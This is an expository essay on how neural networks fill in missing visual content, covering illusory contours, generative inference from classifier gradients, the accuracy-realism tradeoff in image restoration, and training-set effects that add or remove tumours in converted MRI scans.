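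The network's encoding layers compress the picture into an abstract description, which its decoding layers then expand into an image. For each layer, the researchers measured how much its activations differed between every pair of test scenes, and correlated these differences with the differences between brain patterns for the same pairs. In the hidden quarter, the completion network matched activity in V1 and V2 significantly better than VGG16, a network trained to label photographs. The decoding layers matched better than the encoding layers, and the first decoding layer to recover a spatial layout matched best.

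The network contains no loop, although its decoding layers resemble feedback in that they turn an abstract description into local detail. Signals pass once through the encoding layers and once through the decoding layers, and the shortcuts between the two also run forwards. The network puts the detail in new layers, much as an unrolled feedback network would, whereas feedback in the brain would return it to the same early areas that received the image. Svanera and colleagues leave recurrent connections to future work.

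So the network did not need feedback to complete the scenes or to resemble the brain's response to them. The result supports the idea that early visual cortex holds content inferred from the surrounding picture, but it doesn't show how that content gets there. The completion network also differed from VGG16 in its task, architecture and training scenes, which came from the same database as the test scenes. Any of these differences could have contributed to its better match with the brain's response.

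*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network without feedback can also complete Kanizsa figures. The network was a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing patches withheld from photographs. When the researchers hid the gaps between the discs, it drew edges there. In another test, its reconstruction of a hidden line segment changed when they rotated five more distant segments but kept the two adjacent ones fixed, so the network was not simply continuing the nearest lines.

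Li and colleagues also tested what the network had to learn to produce the illusion. They trained one copy further on 100,000 natural images and another on distorted versions that kept much of the texture but disrupted the shapes of objects. They then compared the edges the two copies produced in 20 Kanizsa-type figures with straight or curved sides. The first copy scored 0.516 and the second 0.263 on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with the expected contour. The first copy's edges were also more than three times as strong. Training on natural images affected the illusion, as it did in Pang and colleagues' network, but here there was no feedback loop.

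Pang and colleagues' network received the blank pixels in the gap, so its predictions had to compete with evidence that nothing was there. The masked autoencoder received no pixels from the gap. Like the people who drew what might be behind a white box, it had to fill the gap using only the surrounding image and what it had learned. The autoencoder shows that a network can infer the contour without feedback, but it doesn't explain how an early unit would come to signal that contour despite local evidence against it.

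*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception? (2026)* cites work by Saha and colleagues in which networks that reconstruct images from edges reproduced illusions of surface filling-in. In such a task, the edges constrain the missing surface, and the network learns what usually lies between them.

### Images with no input

All of these networks had an image to work from. A model that Reichert, Seriès and Storkey published in 2013 produces content after its input has gone. They wanted to explain Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who have lost some or all of their sight have vivid hallucinations of objects, faces or whole scenes. Their model is a deep Boltzmann machine, a network of units that switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the units they connect to. Each connection works in both directions with the same strength, and there are no connections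 within a layer. For a unit in the first hidden layer, the probability of being on is

P(on) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = excitability + signals from below + signals from above

After training on images, the network can generate new examples of what it has learned. Removing the input is not enough to explain the hallucinations, because many units may then become inactive. The network therefore also includes homeostatic plasticity, which makes neurons more excitable when their average activity stays too low. This restored activity in the hidden layers, and that activity corresponded to images like those in the training set.

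An invented example shows how a general rise in excitability can produce an organised image. Suppose a unit has an excitability of −4 and normally receives 4 from below and 2 from above. These sum to s = 2, and the unit is on 88% of the time. Without the input from below, s = −2 and the unit is on 12% of the time, or less if the units above also fall silent. If its excitability then rises to −1, it is on 73% of the time when it receives 2 from above, but only 27% when it receives nothing. The higher excitability makes all such units more active, and the signals from above determine which of them are active together.

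In this model, the image can form in the first hidden layer only with feedback. With the input fixed or absent and no lateral connections, the units in that layer can coordinate only through the layer above. The upper layer also depends on signals from below, so the image develops through the interaction between the two layers rather than starting out complete at the top. Its content comes from the learned weights, and random fluctuations help determine which image appears. The model shows that a loss of input combined with a normal adjustment of excitability could produce hallucinations, but not that this happens in people with Charles Bonnet syndrome.

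## Recognition networks whose error signals change their activations

Most image-recognition networks have no feedback connections, but error signals still run backwards through them during training. After the network classifies a picture, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the answer was. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each activation would change the loss, and uses those results to calculate the same for each weight. Ordinary training adjusts the weights and discards the results for the activations.

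Error signals can also be used to change a unit's input instead of its weight. Suppose a unit's activation is a = w × x, where the weight w is 2 and the input x is 3, so a = 6. If the correct activation is 8 and the loss is (a − 8)²/2, a small increase in a lowers the loss at a rate of 2. An increase in w therefore lowers it at a rate of 2 × 3 = 6, and an increase in x at a rate of 2 × 2 = 4. With a step of 0.05, training raises w to 2.3 and a to 6.9. If the weight stays fixed and the input changes instead, x rises to 3.2 and a to 6.4.

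In a deep network, x is usually the activation of an earlier unit. Changing x this way sends a signal from a late layer to an early one while the network is processing a picture, so it counts as feedback. The change is also additive, so it can activate a unit that has no feedforward input.

Google engineers released an early demonstration, DeepDream, in 2015. It repeatedly alters a picture to strengthen the activations of a chosen layer in a trained recognition network, which can make animals appear in clouds. In 2017, Suzuki and colleagues used the idea to build a virtual-reality platform for studying altered perception.

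Toosi and Miller, at Columbia University, think brains may use such signals in normal perception. Their 2024 paper, *Generative perceptual inference in deep neural network models of object recognition*, applied the idea to visual illusions. An October 2025 preprint, *Generative inference unifies feedback processing for learning and perception*, extends it to perceptual grouping, shape completion and patterns that resemble imagination.

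### One step of the update

Toosi has published demonstration code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It runs the procedure on ResNet50, a recognition network with 50 layers:

1. Pass the picture through the network once in the ordinary way.
2. Make a working copy of the picture and pass that through the network.
3. Calculate a score from the output, called the objective, and find its gradient g, which is the direction in which small changes to the working copy would raise the score fastest.
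4. Change the working copy by the rule below, then pass it through the network again and repeat.

x(t + 1) = limit[x(t) + step × g/|g| + noise]

x(t) is the working copy after t rounds, and "limit" pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from its original colour. The weights never change. Dividing g by its length |g| makes every step the same size, so even a very weak gradient produces a full step. The procedure will therefore change almost any picture, so the useful evidence is what appears and where.

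The code offers three objectives. The first, "increase confidence", picks the ten categories, out of 1,000, that the network rated least likely on the first pass and moves the working copy away from them. According to Toosi (2025), the network gives a low-confidence answer for a Kanizsa square on that first pass, which is unsurprising because it never trained on such figures.

The second objective adds random noise to the original picture and records the network's activations for the noisy version. It then changes the working copy to make its activations less like the recorded ones. Toosi mainly uses this method in *Generative Inference Demo* and calls it Prior-Guided Drift Diffusion. The third adds a pull towards a category the user names, such as goldfish, so the user supplies the content, much as an instruction does in an imagery experiment.

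An example with three early units along one side of a Kanizsa square shows how an edge could appear in a gap. The outer two respond to visible edges and the middle one does not, so their activations are (1, 0, 1). A late unit that responds to long edges sums all three with equal weights, and the objective is to raise its response. The gradient is (1, 1, 1), which has a length of about 1.73, so a step of length 0.1 along it would raise each activation by 0.058. If activations are capped at 1, the outer units stay where they are, and the middle one reaches 0.058 after one step and 0.29 after five. But if the late unit's weights were (1, 0, 1), the gradient in the gap would be zero and the middle unit would stay at 0. The picture is the same in both cases, so whether an edge appears depends on the learned weights.

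Toosi's code changes a working copy of the picture. The 2024 figures likewise show changes in "the input to the inference channel", which Toosi and Miller compare to activity in early visual areas. Once the copy contains an edge, edge detectors in the network's first layer respond to it as they would to a drawn one. If the copy counts as part of the system, feedback has therefore created an edge that is absent from the original picture, but if it counts as a new input, the detectors are responding correctly to what they received.

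### Squares, vases and faces

For their first tests, Toosi and Miller used a ResNet50 already trained to recognise objects, without further training. It had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in a way that made it resistant to adversarial noise (small pixel changes chosen to cause a wrong answer). When they ran the procedure on a Kanizsa square, edge-like patterns developed in the area where people see the white square. They show the result after 20 and 40 rounds.

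They also used Rubin's vase, a drawing that people see as either a vase or two faces in profile. The ImageNet network produced a vase-like pattern, while a network with the same architecture trained to recognise faces produced a face-like one.

The second result is more informative than the first. A procedure that only sharpened or extended edges might draw something like a square between the discs whatever the network had learned, but it would change Rubin's vase in the same way in both networks. The two networks had the same architecture and were given the same drawing, so the difference in their results must come from their weights, which differ because of the training pictures and their labels. The effects of the pictures and the labels are hard to separate here, because the networks were trained on different tasks as well as different pictures.

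The drawing supports both interpretations because the vase and the faces share an outline. Training therefore selected between them, which is a weaker effect than producing something the drawing doesn't suggest.

*Unifying Gestalt Principles Through Inference-Time Prior Integration*, a 2025 workshop paper by Toosi and Miller, adds a control for the Kanizsa result. Networks trained on pictures of objects produced the illusion, but networks trained only on faces or only on scenes did not. This is good evidence that the illusion is not just a side effect of the procedure, provided that the researchers searched equally hard for settings that would work in each network. The scene networks' failure is a little surprising, because scenes are full of edges that pass behind other things and continue on the far side, so a network should have been able to learn from them how edges usually continue.

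The 2024 paper shows examples of the patterns but does not measure them. Pang and colleagues measured the difference between inward-facing and outward-facing discs, which also let them show that the difference shrank but remained visible when they added heavy noise to the pictures. The same comparison would be a good test for generative inference, because if equally strong edges appeared between outward-facing discs, the patterns would have little to do with an illusory square.

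Toosi and Miller write that their results confirm the causal role of feedback, as in the mouse experiments. But in this procedure, only the backward signal organises the changes, so no illusory pattern could form without it. The 2025 preprint reports that the layers receiving feedback show delayed responses, and that these responses disappear when the feedback connections are disrupted. Some of that also follows from the design, since the first pass is feedforward and any added content has to come later. The model matches the mouse V1 recordings, but many other models with driving feedback would match them too.

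### Patterns grown from noise

The project page for Toosi and Miller's *Generative Inference* places these effects on a scale from pure sensory evidence to pure prior knowledge. Recognising a clear photograph is at the sensory end, and the Kanizsa square is somewhere in between. At the prior-knowledge end, the network starts from random noise and patterns emerge from it.

*Brain-like Flexible Visual Inference by Harnessing Feedback-Feedforward Alignment*, a predecessor from 2023, explains in more detail how this can happen. Toosi and Issa trained two paths together. The feedforward path turns a picture of a handwritten digit into ten numbers, one for each digit, and the feedback path turns those numbers back into a picture. During training, each path helps to train the other, because the classification error travels back through the feedback path's weights and the reconstruction error travels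 through the feedforward path's weights.

After training, Toosi and Issa ran the two paths in a loop. In each round, the picture goes up to the ten numbers and back down to a reconstruction. The program then moves the picture part of the way towards that reconstruction and adds fresh noise. When they started from noise alone, recognisable digits formed. The paper's examples took between 45 and 101 rounds. More noise in each round gave better-looking digits, and they suggest that spontaneous firing in the visual cortex might refine hallucinations in a similar way.

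The same loop can complete a digit behind a black square 15 pixels wide. This test simulated a viewer who had seen the covered digit only briefly, so the original picture had no further effect once the loop had started. From then on, only the working picture kept the visible strokes in place. In the simulation of mental imagery, adding the average activation pattern for one digit in every round produced a picture of that digit.

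A digit that grows from noise was absent from the whole image, while a partly covered digit is missing only the covered part. Ten numbers cannot hold much detail about a pen stroke, so most of that detail must come from the feedback path's weights. Those weights were trained only on digits, so a digit is about the only thing the loop could have produced.

Toosi and Issa acknowledge that they judged the pictures mainly by eye. They also found the method hard to scale. It performed worse than ordinary backpropagation on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and they ran the later tests only on digits.

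In one of their controls, they took networks trained by ordinary backpropagation to classify digits and ran the training path backwards as a generator, in the same kind of loop. These networks' responses drifted over repeated rounds, whereas classification and reconstruction stayed stable in the jointly trained network. Toosi and Miller later got organised patterns from an ordinary backpropagation path, but their method differed in at least two ways. Their network had robust training, and they sent an error signal down the path instead of the category scores. It would be useful to know how much each change matters.

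### What the gradient of a classifier can contain

Toosi and Miller (2024) report in *Illusions as Features* that the backward errors in a recognition network approximate the gradient of log p(x|y), where p(x|y) is the probability of the image x among images of class y. This gradient, called a score function, points from an image towards similar images that are more typical of the class. A network that supplied it would contain a generative model and could produce new images, even if it had only been trained to label them.

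Bayes' rule gives the relation between this gradient and the one that a classifier supplies. A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of a class given the image:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) × p(y) / p(x)

Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to the image removes p(y), which does not depend on x:

gradient of log p(y|x) = gradient of log p(x|y) − gradient of log p(x)

Even a perfect classifier's gradient is therefore the score for the class minus a term that points towards images that are common in general. The gradient matches the class score only where that term is small.

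Suppose an "image" is a single number x, which averages 1 in class A and −1 in class B. The standard deviation is 1 in both classes, and the classes are equally common. At x = 0, the score and the classifier's gradient for class A both equal 1, so the classifier's gradient points towards typical members of the class. At x = 3, the score is 1 − 3 = −2, which points back towards the typical value. But the classifier's gradient is about +0.005, because moving further from class B makes class A very slightly more certain. Toosi's code would rescale that tiny gradient to a full step in the wrong direction, and only the limit on the size of the change would stop it.

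Anything that all classes have in common can cancel out of a classifier's gradient completely. Edges tend to continue in a straight line whatever object they belong to, so a perfect classifier's gradient need not reflect this regularity, which could otherwise help complete the Kanizsa square. The gradient could still reflect square outlines if they helped to distinguish categories, and this might explain why networks trained on objects produced the illusion when networks trained on scenes did not. Real classifiers are imperfect, though, and their gradients may keep regularities that cancel in the ideal case.

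The 2025 preprint makes a weaker claim than the 2024 paper. It states that, under certain assumptions, gradients of classification error approximate directions that are "informative about the data distribution". The equation is consistent with this, since the classifier's gradient contains the score for the class, but such a direction need not lead towards a natural image.

The classifier must also have accurate gradients, which accurate answers don't guarantee. *Controlling Dependence in Implicit Generative Models via Spread Mutual Information* (2026) proves, in work on a different problem, that smooth classifiers can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss while the error in their gradients grows without limit. For example, if two classes are impossible to tell apart, the log odds should be 0 everywhere. A classifier that outputs log odds of 0.01 × sin(10,000x) is never off by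 more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −100 and 100 when it should be 0.

### Why robust training matters

Ordinary recognition networks are vulnerable to adversarial noise because their answers can depend on faint patterns in the pixels. Suppose a network distinguishes cats from dogs by the score a + 10b. The animal's overall shape, a, is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while a faint texture, b, is 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. Both contribute equally to the score. But the gradient is (1, 10), so following it mostly changes the texture, and people may see no difference in the picture.

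Robust training searches for the small change to each training picture that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the altered picture. In this example, a change of 0.2 can reverse the texture completely but only reduces the shape signal from 1 to 0.8. The network therefore does better if it relies on shape, and its gradient then points towards changes in shape that people can see.

The same thing follows more generally from calculus. If the altered picture can be at most a distance ε from the original, the worst change raises the loss by about ε × |g|, where g is the gradient of the loss. Training against such changes penalises large gradients, except where the network needs them to tell the classes apart. The download address for the robust network in Toosi's code gives ε as 3. If this is the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values, a change of that size spread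 evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour picture alters each one by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Robust training makes the theory more plausible but doesn't prove it. It limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly, but the output can still have tiny ripples like those in the sine example. It also doesn't obviously restore what the classes have in common. Toosi's code also includes a standard ResNet50, and running the same procedure on it with the same settings would be an easy way to show how much of the illusion depends on robust training.

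The argument also concerns classification error, while the demo mostly compares activations with those for a noisy copy. That method needs its own explanation. For small changes, a network responds almost linearly, so its responses can be summarised by a matrix J that lists how much each activation changes with each pixel. Write n for the noise in the noisy copy and d for the change made to the working copy so far. The gradient is then proportional to

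JᵀJ(d − n)

Each step enlarges the patterns in d − n that affect the activations most. If one pattern grows by 40% per step and another by 10%, the ratio of the first to the second will have grown by a factor of 11 after ten steps. The rescaling in the code would change these numbers, but not which pattern comes to dominate. The picture ends up dominated by whatever the network has learned to respond to strongly. This learned content could well include the outline of a square, but the image that produces the strongest response is not necessarily the most probable one.

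In this approximation, the random noise also determines whether a pattern is added or subtracted, so a lighter square should appear about as often as a darker one. The network's nonlinear responses may favor one over the other, and repeated runs with new noise would show whether they do.

### What the experimenter chooses

Whoever runs the procedure chooses the objective, the layer, the amount of noise, the step size, the number of rounds and how far each pixel may change. Toosi's demo comes with "optimal parameters" for each illusion. That is sensible in a demonstration, but it makes a human-like result on each of eight illusions weaker evidence than if the same settings had produced them all. A fairer test would fix the settings on one illusion, then apply them unchanged to the others and to control figures in which people see nothing unusual.

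The code's default limit lets each pixel move a distance of up to 0.5 in a space where red, green and blue each run from 0 to 1. A white pixel in the gap could therefore darken by 0.29 in all three colours, far more than the difference of about 0.02 in Pang and colleagues' reconstruction. The code also has a mask, off by default, that permits larger changes inside a circle the user places. If the user put the circle over the expected square, they would partly determine where the new content appeared.

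The stopping point is harder to justify than the other settings. Toosi and Miller (2024) describe repeating the update until it converges, but they illustrate it at rounds 20 and 40. They also state that their method "is not a dynamical model", so a round does not correspond to any number of milliseconds. The order of events in the model can still be compared with the order in the brain, since feedforward activity comes first in both.

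The same algorithm can also be used for interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. Toosi lists a 2025 workshop paper that presents Prior-Guided Drift Diffusion as a method for this. Kobayashi and Nishida describe their own search as a way to visualise what a network perceives. It also sends gradients back to the pixels, looking for an image that reproduces the network's early activations. The search produced blurry but discernible illusory surfaces even from networks trained to predict responses in human early visual cortex. Unlike generative inference, it doesn't change the network's activations for the illusory figure.

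In everyday use, a recognition network makes one forward pass and never runs its backward path, so its activations for a Kanizsa square lack the features that generative inference adds. Those features show what the weights could produce if another program used them for generative inference.

### Whether a brain could do the same

Exact backpropagation requires the backward path to use the same weights as the forward path, and nobody knows how a brain would copy weights from one set of connections to another. Toosi and Issa's network reduces this problem because its two paths learn separately and their weights become more alike during training. An approximate error path therefore doesn't need copied weights, at least in a small network that classifies digits.

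The errors would also have to travel without disrupting the feedforward signals they depend on. Toosi and Issa cite recordings by Semedo and colleagues (2022) in which feedforward and feedback signals appeared to use different patterns of activity. This makes separate channels plausible but doesn't establish that the feedback channel carries errors.

Illusory contours can arise without a classifier's error signal. In Pang and colleagues' network, predictions created the illusion and error correction weakened it. In generative inference, an error signal creates the illusion because the objective rewards either confidence or distance from a noisy copy.

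An animal experiment might distinguish the two mechanisms. When a network of this kind assigns a probability p to a category, the error signal that would raise log p starts at the output with a size of 1 − p. The signal therefore becomes fifty times weaker, falling from 0.5 to 0.01, as p rises from 0.5 to 0.99. A prediction like the one in Pang and colleagues' network need not weaken as certainty grows. Researchers could train mice until they report the illusory bar with near certainty, then measure whether feedback still drives V1 neurons with receptive fields in the gap as strongly as it did early in training. This test would not distinguish the mechanisms if the brain rescaled its errors to a fixed size, as Toosi's code does.

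## Image restoration networks that add detail missing from the data

Image restoration networks turn a noisy, blurred or incomplete picture into a clean one. Their output often contains detail that the damaged picture lacks, but many of them have no feedback in the sense that a brain has it. Signals run once from the damaged picture to the restored one, as in Svanera and colleagues' completion network. Because such a network has no feedback to remove, it can show what a learned prior can add to an image but not what feedback adds.

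Restoration has one advantage over work on illusions because researchers usually start with a clean picture and damage it themselves, so they can check every added detail against the original.

### Two pixels and one measurement

Suppose a picture has two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a camera records only their mean, 0.5. Any pair of values that adds up to 1 fits this measurement, including (0, 1), (1, 0) and mid-grey (0.5, 0.5). A program that outputs one pair must therefore get the difference between the pixels from somewhere other than the camera. This is true even if it outputs mid-grey, because the camera didn't measure whether the difference was zero.

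Medical scanners have the same problem on a larger scale. In computed tomography, the scanner measures the total density along many lines through the body, and a program computes an image that fits those totals. Different images can fit the same totals. For example, suppose a scanner measures only the sum of each row and column in a two-by-two-pixel image. If the top left and bottom right pixels are 1 and the other two are 0, every sum is 1. Swapping the 1s and 0s gives the same sums, so the scanner's measurements can't distinguish the two images.

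A program can split any reconstruction of this picture into a part that the measurements fix and a part they leave open. The fixed part is a uniform grey of 0.5. The open part is a chequerboard, which adds 0.5 to the pixels on one diagonal and subtracts 0.5 from the pixels on the other. Any chequerboard in the reconstruction came from the program's assumptions or its training, so nobody can check it against the scan. It may still be right, and usually will be if nearly everyone scanned so far had the same chequerboard. The split requires an exact formula for what the scanner measured, which not every application has.

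### Realism costs accuracy

If the two pixels in the earlier example are always (0, 1) or (1, 0), with equal chance, a program that answers (0.5, 0.5) has a squared error of 0.25 per pixel, or 0.5 in total, whichever pair is correct. A program that picks one of the sharp pairs has a total error of 0 when right and 2 when wrong, which averages 1.0. Training to minimize squared error therefore produces grey, even though a grey pair never occurs.

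Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this conflict is general. By distortion they mean the average difference between the restored picture and the original. By perceptual quality they mean how closely the restored pictures, as a group, resemble natural ones, whether or not each matches its own original. They define it by how often an ideal observer could tell a restored picture from a real one:

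success rate = ½ + ½ × distance between the two sets of pictures

The distance is 0 if each picture has the same probability in both sets and 1 if the sets don't overlap. In the two-pixel example, the observer always spots the grey pair, so the success rate is 1. If the program picks a sharp pair at random, the success rate is ½, the same as guessing. Blau and Michaeli showed that near the limit of what any method can achieve, a gain in accuracy makes the restored pictures easier to tell from real ones. This holds for every measure of distortion, as long as the damage destroyed some information, so switching to a different measure will not remove the conflict.

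For squared error there is an exact formula, which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) credits to work from 2021. It measures realism by how far the restored pictures would have to move, on average, to match the real ones:

D = D\* + (P\* − P)²

D\* is the smallest possible error, and P\* is the distance from the most accurate restorations to real pictures. D is the smallest possible error when that distance is reduced to P. For the two pixels, D\* and P\*² are both 0.5, so perfect realism (P = 0) gives an error of 1.0, as before. A program that moves only halfway from grey to a realistic picture, to (0.25, 0.75) or (0.75, 0.25), has an average error of 0.625. The first half of the move adds 0.125 to the error, and the second half adds 0.375.

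The best compromises between accuracy and realism all lie on a straight path from the most accurate image to a fully realistic one, so a user can choose how much unmeasured detail to accept. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) describes several methods that let users make this choice after training, without a separate network for each setting.

Choosing the most probable picture instead of the average does not solve the problem. Blau and Michaeli tested this with noisy grids of small images, drawn from 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blanks. As the noise increased, the most probable restoration was blank more often. Each digit image is only one of 59,400, while identical blanks make up one image in eleven. Once the noise hides the digit almost completely, a blank is therefore the most probable single image, even though ten images in eleven contain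 a digit. A prior can thus remove features from a picture as well as add them.

Adding detail this way does not break the limit from information theory. The sharp guess contains more detail than the grey one, but it is right only half the time, by chance. Blau and Michaeli point out that a program could achieve perfect realism by ignoring the damaged picture and picking natural images at random.

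### How a denoiser contains a prior

A denoiser is a network trained to remove noise from pictures. Under squared error, its ideal output is the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a pixel is 0 in half of clean pictures and 1 in the other half, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the noisy value is 0.6, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.92 that the clean value was 1, so the ideal output is 0.92. If the noisy value is 0.4, the ideal output is 0.08. In both cases, the denoiser moves the pixel closer to 0 or 1, the only values it has in clean pictures.

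A standard result in statistics makes this exact. With noise of variance σ²,

ideal output − noisy value = σ² × gradient of log p(noisy value)

Here p is the probability density of noisy values. The correction points in the direction that makes the noisy picture more probable, so a network that learns only to remove noise also learns a prior over pictures. The score function, which Toosi and Miller hoped to find in a classifier, gives this direction. Unlike a perfect classifier's gradient, a perfect denoiser's correction keeps the regularities that all categories share, because the denoiser has to get every part of the picture right.

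However, a more probable image does not necessarily look more natural to a person. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* uses a network's average denoising error as a rough substitute for how improbable an image is, and reports that the error can fall when someone deletes an object's shadow. Deleting the shadow makes the scene physically wrong but also simpler, and simple images are easier to predict. Blau and Michaeli's blank images show a related problem.

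### Where repeated denoising resembles feedback

A diffusion model generates a picture by applying a denoising network many times. It starts from random noise, and the network removes a little noise at each step, then takes the result as its next input, until a clean picture remains. For restoration, a program can also correct the picture at each step so that it fits the measurements.

Suppose the two-pixel picture has reached (0.3, 0.9). Its mean is 0.6, but the camera recorded a mean of 0.5, so the program subtracts 0.1 from each pixel and gets (0.2, 0.8). This corrects the mean, but it can't change the 0.6 difference between the pixels because the camera never measured that difference. In Pang and colleagues' network, by contrast, the error correction did act on the invented detail, because the input included the gap between the discs.

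The random starting noise determines whether this model produces (0, 1) or (1, 0). A researcher can therefore run it several times and look for details that change between runs, since the measurements did not fix them. Details that stay the same are harder to judge, because a model trained only on pictures of the form (0, 1) would produce that pair every time, even though the measurements also allow (1, 0).

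Diffusion resembles a feedback loop because the output of the last layer returns to the first. Something the network infers from the whole picture in one round can change its early activations in the next. But signals run only forwards within each round, and the basic method carries over only the working picture between rounds, not the activations, as in Toosi's procedure. In the brain, feedback reaches V1 neurons directly, without first being turned into a picture, while signals from the eye are still arriving. A diffusion model with a fixed number of rounds can be unrolled, in van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's way, into one very deep feedforward network.

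Some neuroscientists use diffusion to model feedback. *A Feedback Mechanism in Generative Networks to Remove Visual Degradation* (Tolooshams, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, describes a diffusion network that learned to generate faces and then restored partly covered ones. A feedback mechanism corrects the network's representations so that they better account for the visible part of the face. Face cells in macaques respond later to degraded faces than to clear ones, and information about the face also appeared later in the network's feedback when the picture was degraded.

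This parallel is suggestive but weak. Many iterative processes take longer on harder images, so a delay does not show which kind of process caused it. In Shi's later thesis, the order in which the two face patches recovered also counts against top-down prediction.

### Tumours that depend on the training set

The quality of a prior depends on the images it was learned from. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018), Cohen, Luck and Honari tested this by training networks to convert one type of brain MRI scan (Flair) into another (T1) and varying the proportion of training images that contained tumours. They used synthetic scans for which both versions existed, so they could compare each conversion with the correct T1 image.

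The study compared three training methods. CycleGAN uses a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell converted scans from real T1 scans, while the converter learns to produce scans that the discriminator misclassifies as real. In place of matching pairs of scans, CycleGAN requires that converting a scan to T1 and back should recover the original. The second method, a conditional GAN, shows the discriminator matching pairs. The third has no discriminator and minimises the average difference between each pixel and its correct value.

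For each method, Cohen and colleagues trained 11 networks, varying the share of T1 training scans with tumours from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. For CycleGAN, half of the Flair training scans always contained tumours, while the paired methods had to use the same proportion in T1 and Flair. They then converted 300 new scans, 53% of them with tumours, and used a separate classifier to label each converted scan as showing a tumour or not.

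With CycleGAN, the proportion of converted scans classified as having tumours rose with the proportion in the T1 training set. The network trained with the lowest proportion removed tumours from sick patients' scans, and the one trained with the highest added tumours to healthy patients' scans. If no real T1 scan in the training set has a tumour, the discriminator can identify any converted scan that has one as a fake, so the converter learns to remove tumours. To match such a training set perfectly, it would have to remove them from all of the roughly 159 test scans that have them.

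In the two-pixel example, the camera's measurement did not determine the difference between the pixels. Here, the Flair scans showed the tumours, but the CycleGAN still removed some of them. Its training objective rewarded outputs that were realistic as a collection, even where that conflicted with the input. Converting the scan back to Flair did not prevent this. Cohen and colleagues note that a converter can hide the information it needs to reverse the conversion in its output. A doctor might then be unable to see a tumour even though the pixels still contain some trace of it.

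The conditional GAN gave steadier classifications, but its pixel errors still changed with the mix of healthy and tumour scans in the training set. The method without a discriminator depended least on this mix. It failed mainly when the training set contained no tumours. It coped with healthy scans after training only on scans with tumours, probably because those scans also contain healthy tissue.

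The classifier was right only 80% of the time, so the exact proportions are uncertain. It also missed errors that were visible in the pictures, including tumours that shrank or grew while the label stayed correct. Cohen and colleagues call their demonstration a caricature. A hospital would be unlikely to train on scans from healthy people alone, but a rare disease could be missing from a training set by accident. The experiment also predates diffusion models. These learn the distribution of their training pictures too, so the same risk applies in principle, but their error rates need to be measured separately.

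Li and colleagues test more cleanly how training affects invented detail, because their masked autoencoder received the same visible pixels in each condition. They hid one side of a cross. The network could continue the nearby edge in a straight line or add an arm to match the one on the opposite side, and both completions fit the visible part. Across 72 versions of the figure, the original network and a copy trained further on natural images tended to add the arm. A second copy, trained on images with distorted shapes, drew the straight edge. Its average squared error was 0.0074 against the straight completion and 0.2468 against the extra arm.

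In another test, Li and colleagues hid one dot in a symmetrical arrangement and moved its visible partner on the other side by up to 12 pixels. The restored dot moved with its partner, although nothing next to the hidden region had changed.

### Brightness illusions in the restored picture

Some restoration networks also reproduce illusions of brightness, in which identical greys look different because of what surrounds them. *Color illusions also deceive CNNs for low-level vision tasks* (2020) found such errors in the output of feedforward networks trained on natural images for tasks such as denoising and deblurring. Some of the networks' illusions differed from human ones, but they were generally similar because the networks behave roughly like filters that compare each point with its surroundings.

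In an invented example, the output at each point is the brightness there minus a fifth of the average brightness around it. A grey of 0.5 on a black background (0) gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The same grey on a white background (1) gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so it comes out darker, as it does for people. The subtraction produces this effect without feedback or any knowledge of objects.

Saha and Alvarez (2024), in *Evaluating the Role of Edge-to-Surface Reconstruction as a Unifying Explanation*, gave a network only the edges in a picture, so it had to infer brightness to restore the surfaces between them. They compared its output with the judgements of 59 people, who matched the brightness of a disc seen against dark or light haze. The network's errors were consistent with the human illusion.

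The Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet illusion shows how inferring brightness from edges alone can go wrong. In a row of pixels with the values 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60, 0.40, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.50, the two ends are equally bright. If a record of the edges keeps the sharp drop from 0.60 to 0.40 but loses the gentle slopes, the most likely scene is a light surface next to a darker one. People see roughly that even in the complete picture.

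Saha and Alvarez also tested a Kanizsa square. The network reproduced the illusions in their set when edge information was present and the same side of the edge was lighter all the way around the illusory surface. A Kanizsa figure with dark discs can meet this condition because the square's side is lighter at every notch. Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026) report in *A Unified Account of Lightness Illusions via Edge-Based Reconstruction of Natural Images* that networks trained this way reproduce a wide range of lightness illusions. Some theorists had thought that the most complex of these required the visual system to work out the lighting and the scene's three-dimensional layout.

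The illusory brightness in these experiments appears in the output image, which does not show whether the early layers also contain it. The network has to supply absolute brightness because the edge-only input discards most of that information. People still see the illusion even though they receive the brightness as well as the edges.

*A deep convolutional neural network trained for lightness constancy* describes a network that learned to estimate how much light each surface in a rendered scene reflects, whatever the illumination. The network reproduced most of the human illusions it was tested on, but not White's illusion or the checkerboard illusion. York University's *How AI is helping York academics understand human vision*, which appears to describe the same research, reports a control experiment in which the illusion effect disappeared when the researchers trained the system to clean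 up blurred or distorted pictures instead.

That result seems to contradict the earlier findings on denoising and deblurring, but the networks, pictures and illusions all differed, so there may be no conflict. The amount of brightness information that survives the damage probably also matters. A slightly blurred grey patch still has almost the right grey in the middle, so the best restoration leaves it unchanged. A record of edges doesn't contain that grey, so the network has to infer it. An experimenter could test this explanation by varying the amount of brightness information in the input, while keeping the network and the training pictures the same, and checking whether the illusion grows as the information is removed.

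### A signal in the activations that never reaches the picture

In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) studied the internal activations of denoisers rather than their output. They used 35 colour illusions, each with two regions that are physically identical but look different to people. They added noise to each picture, passed it once through a trained denoiser and recorded the difference between the activations at the two regions.

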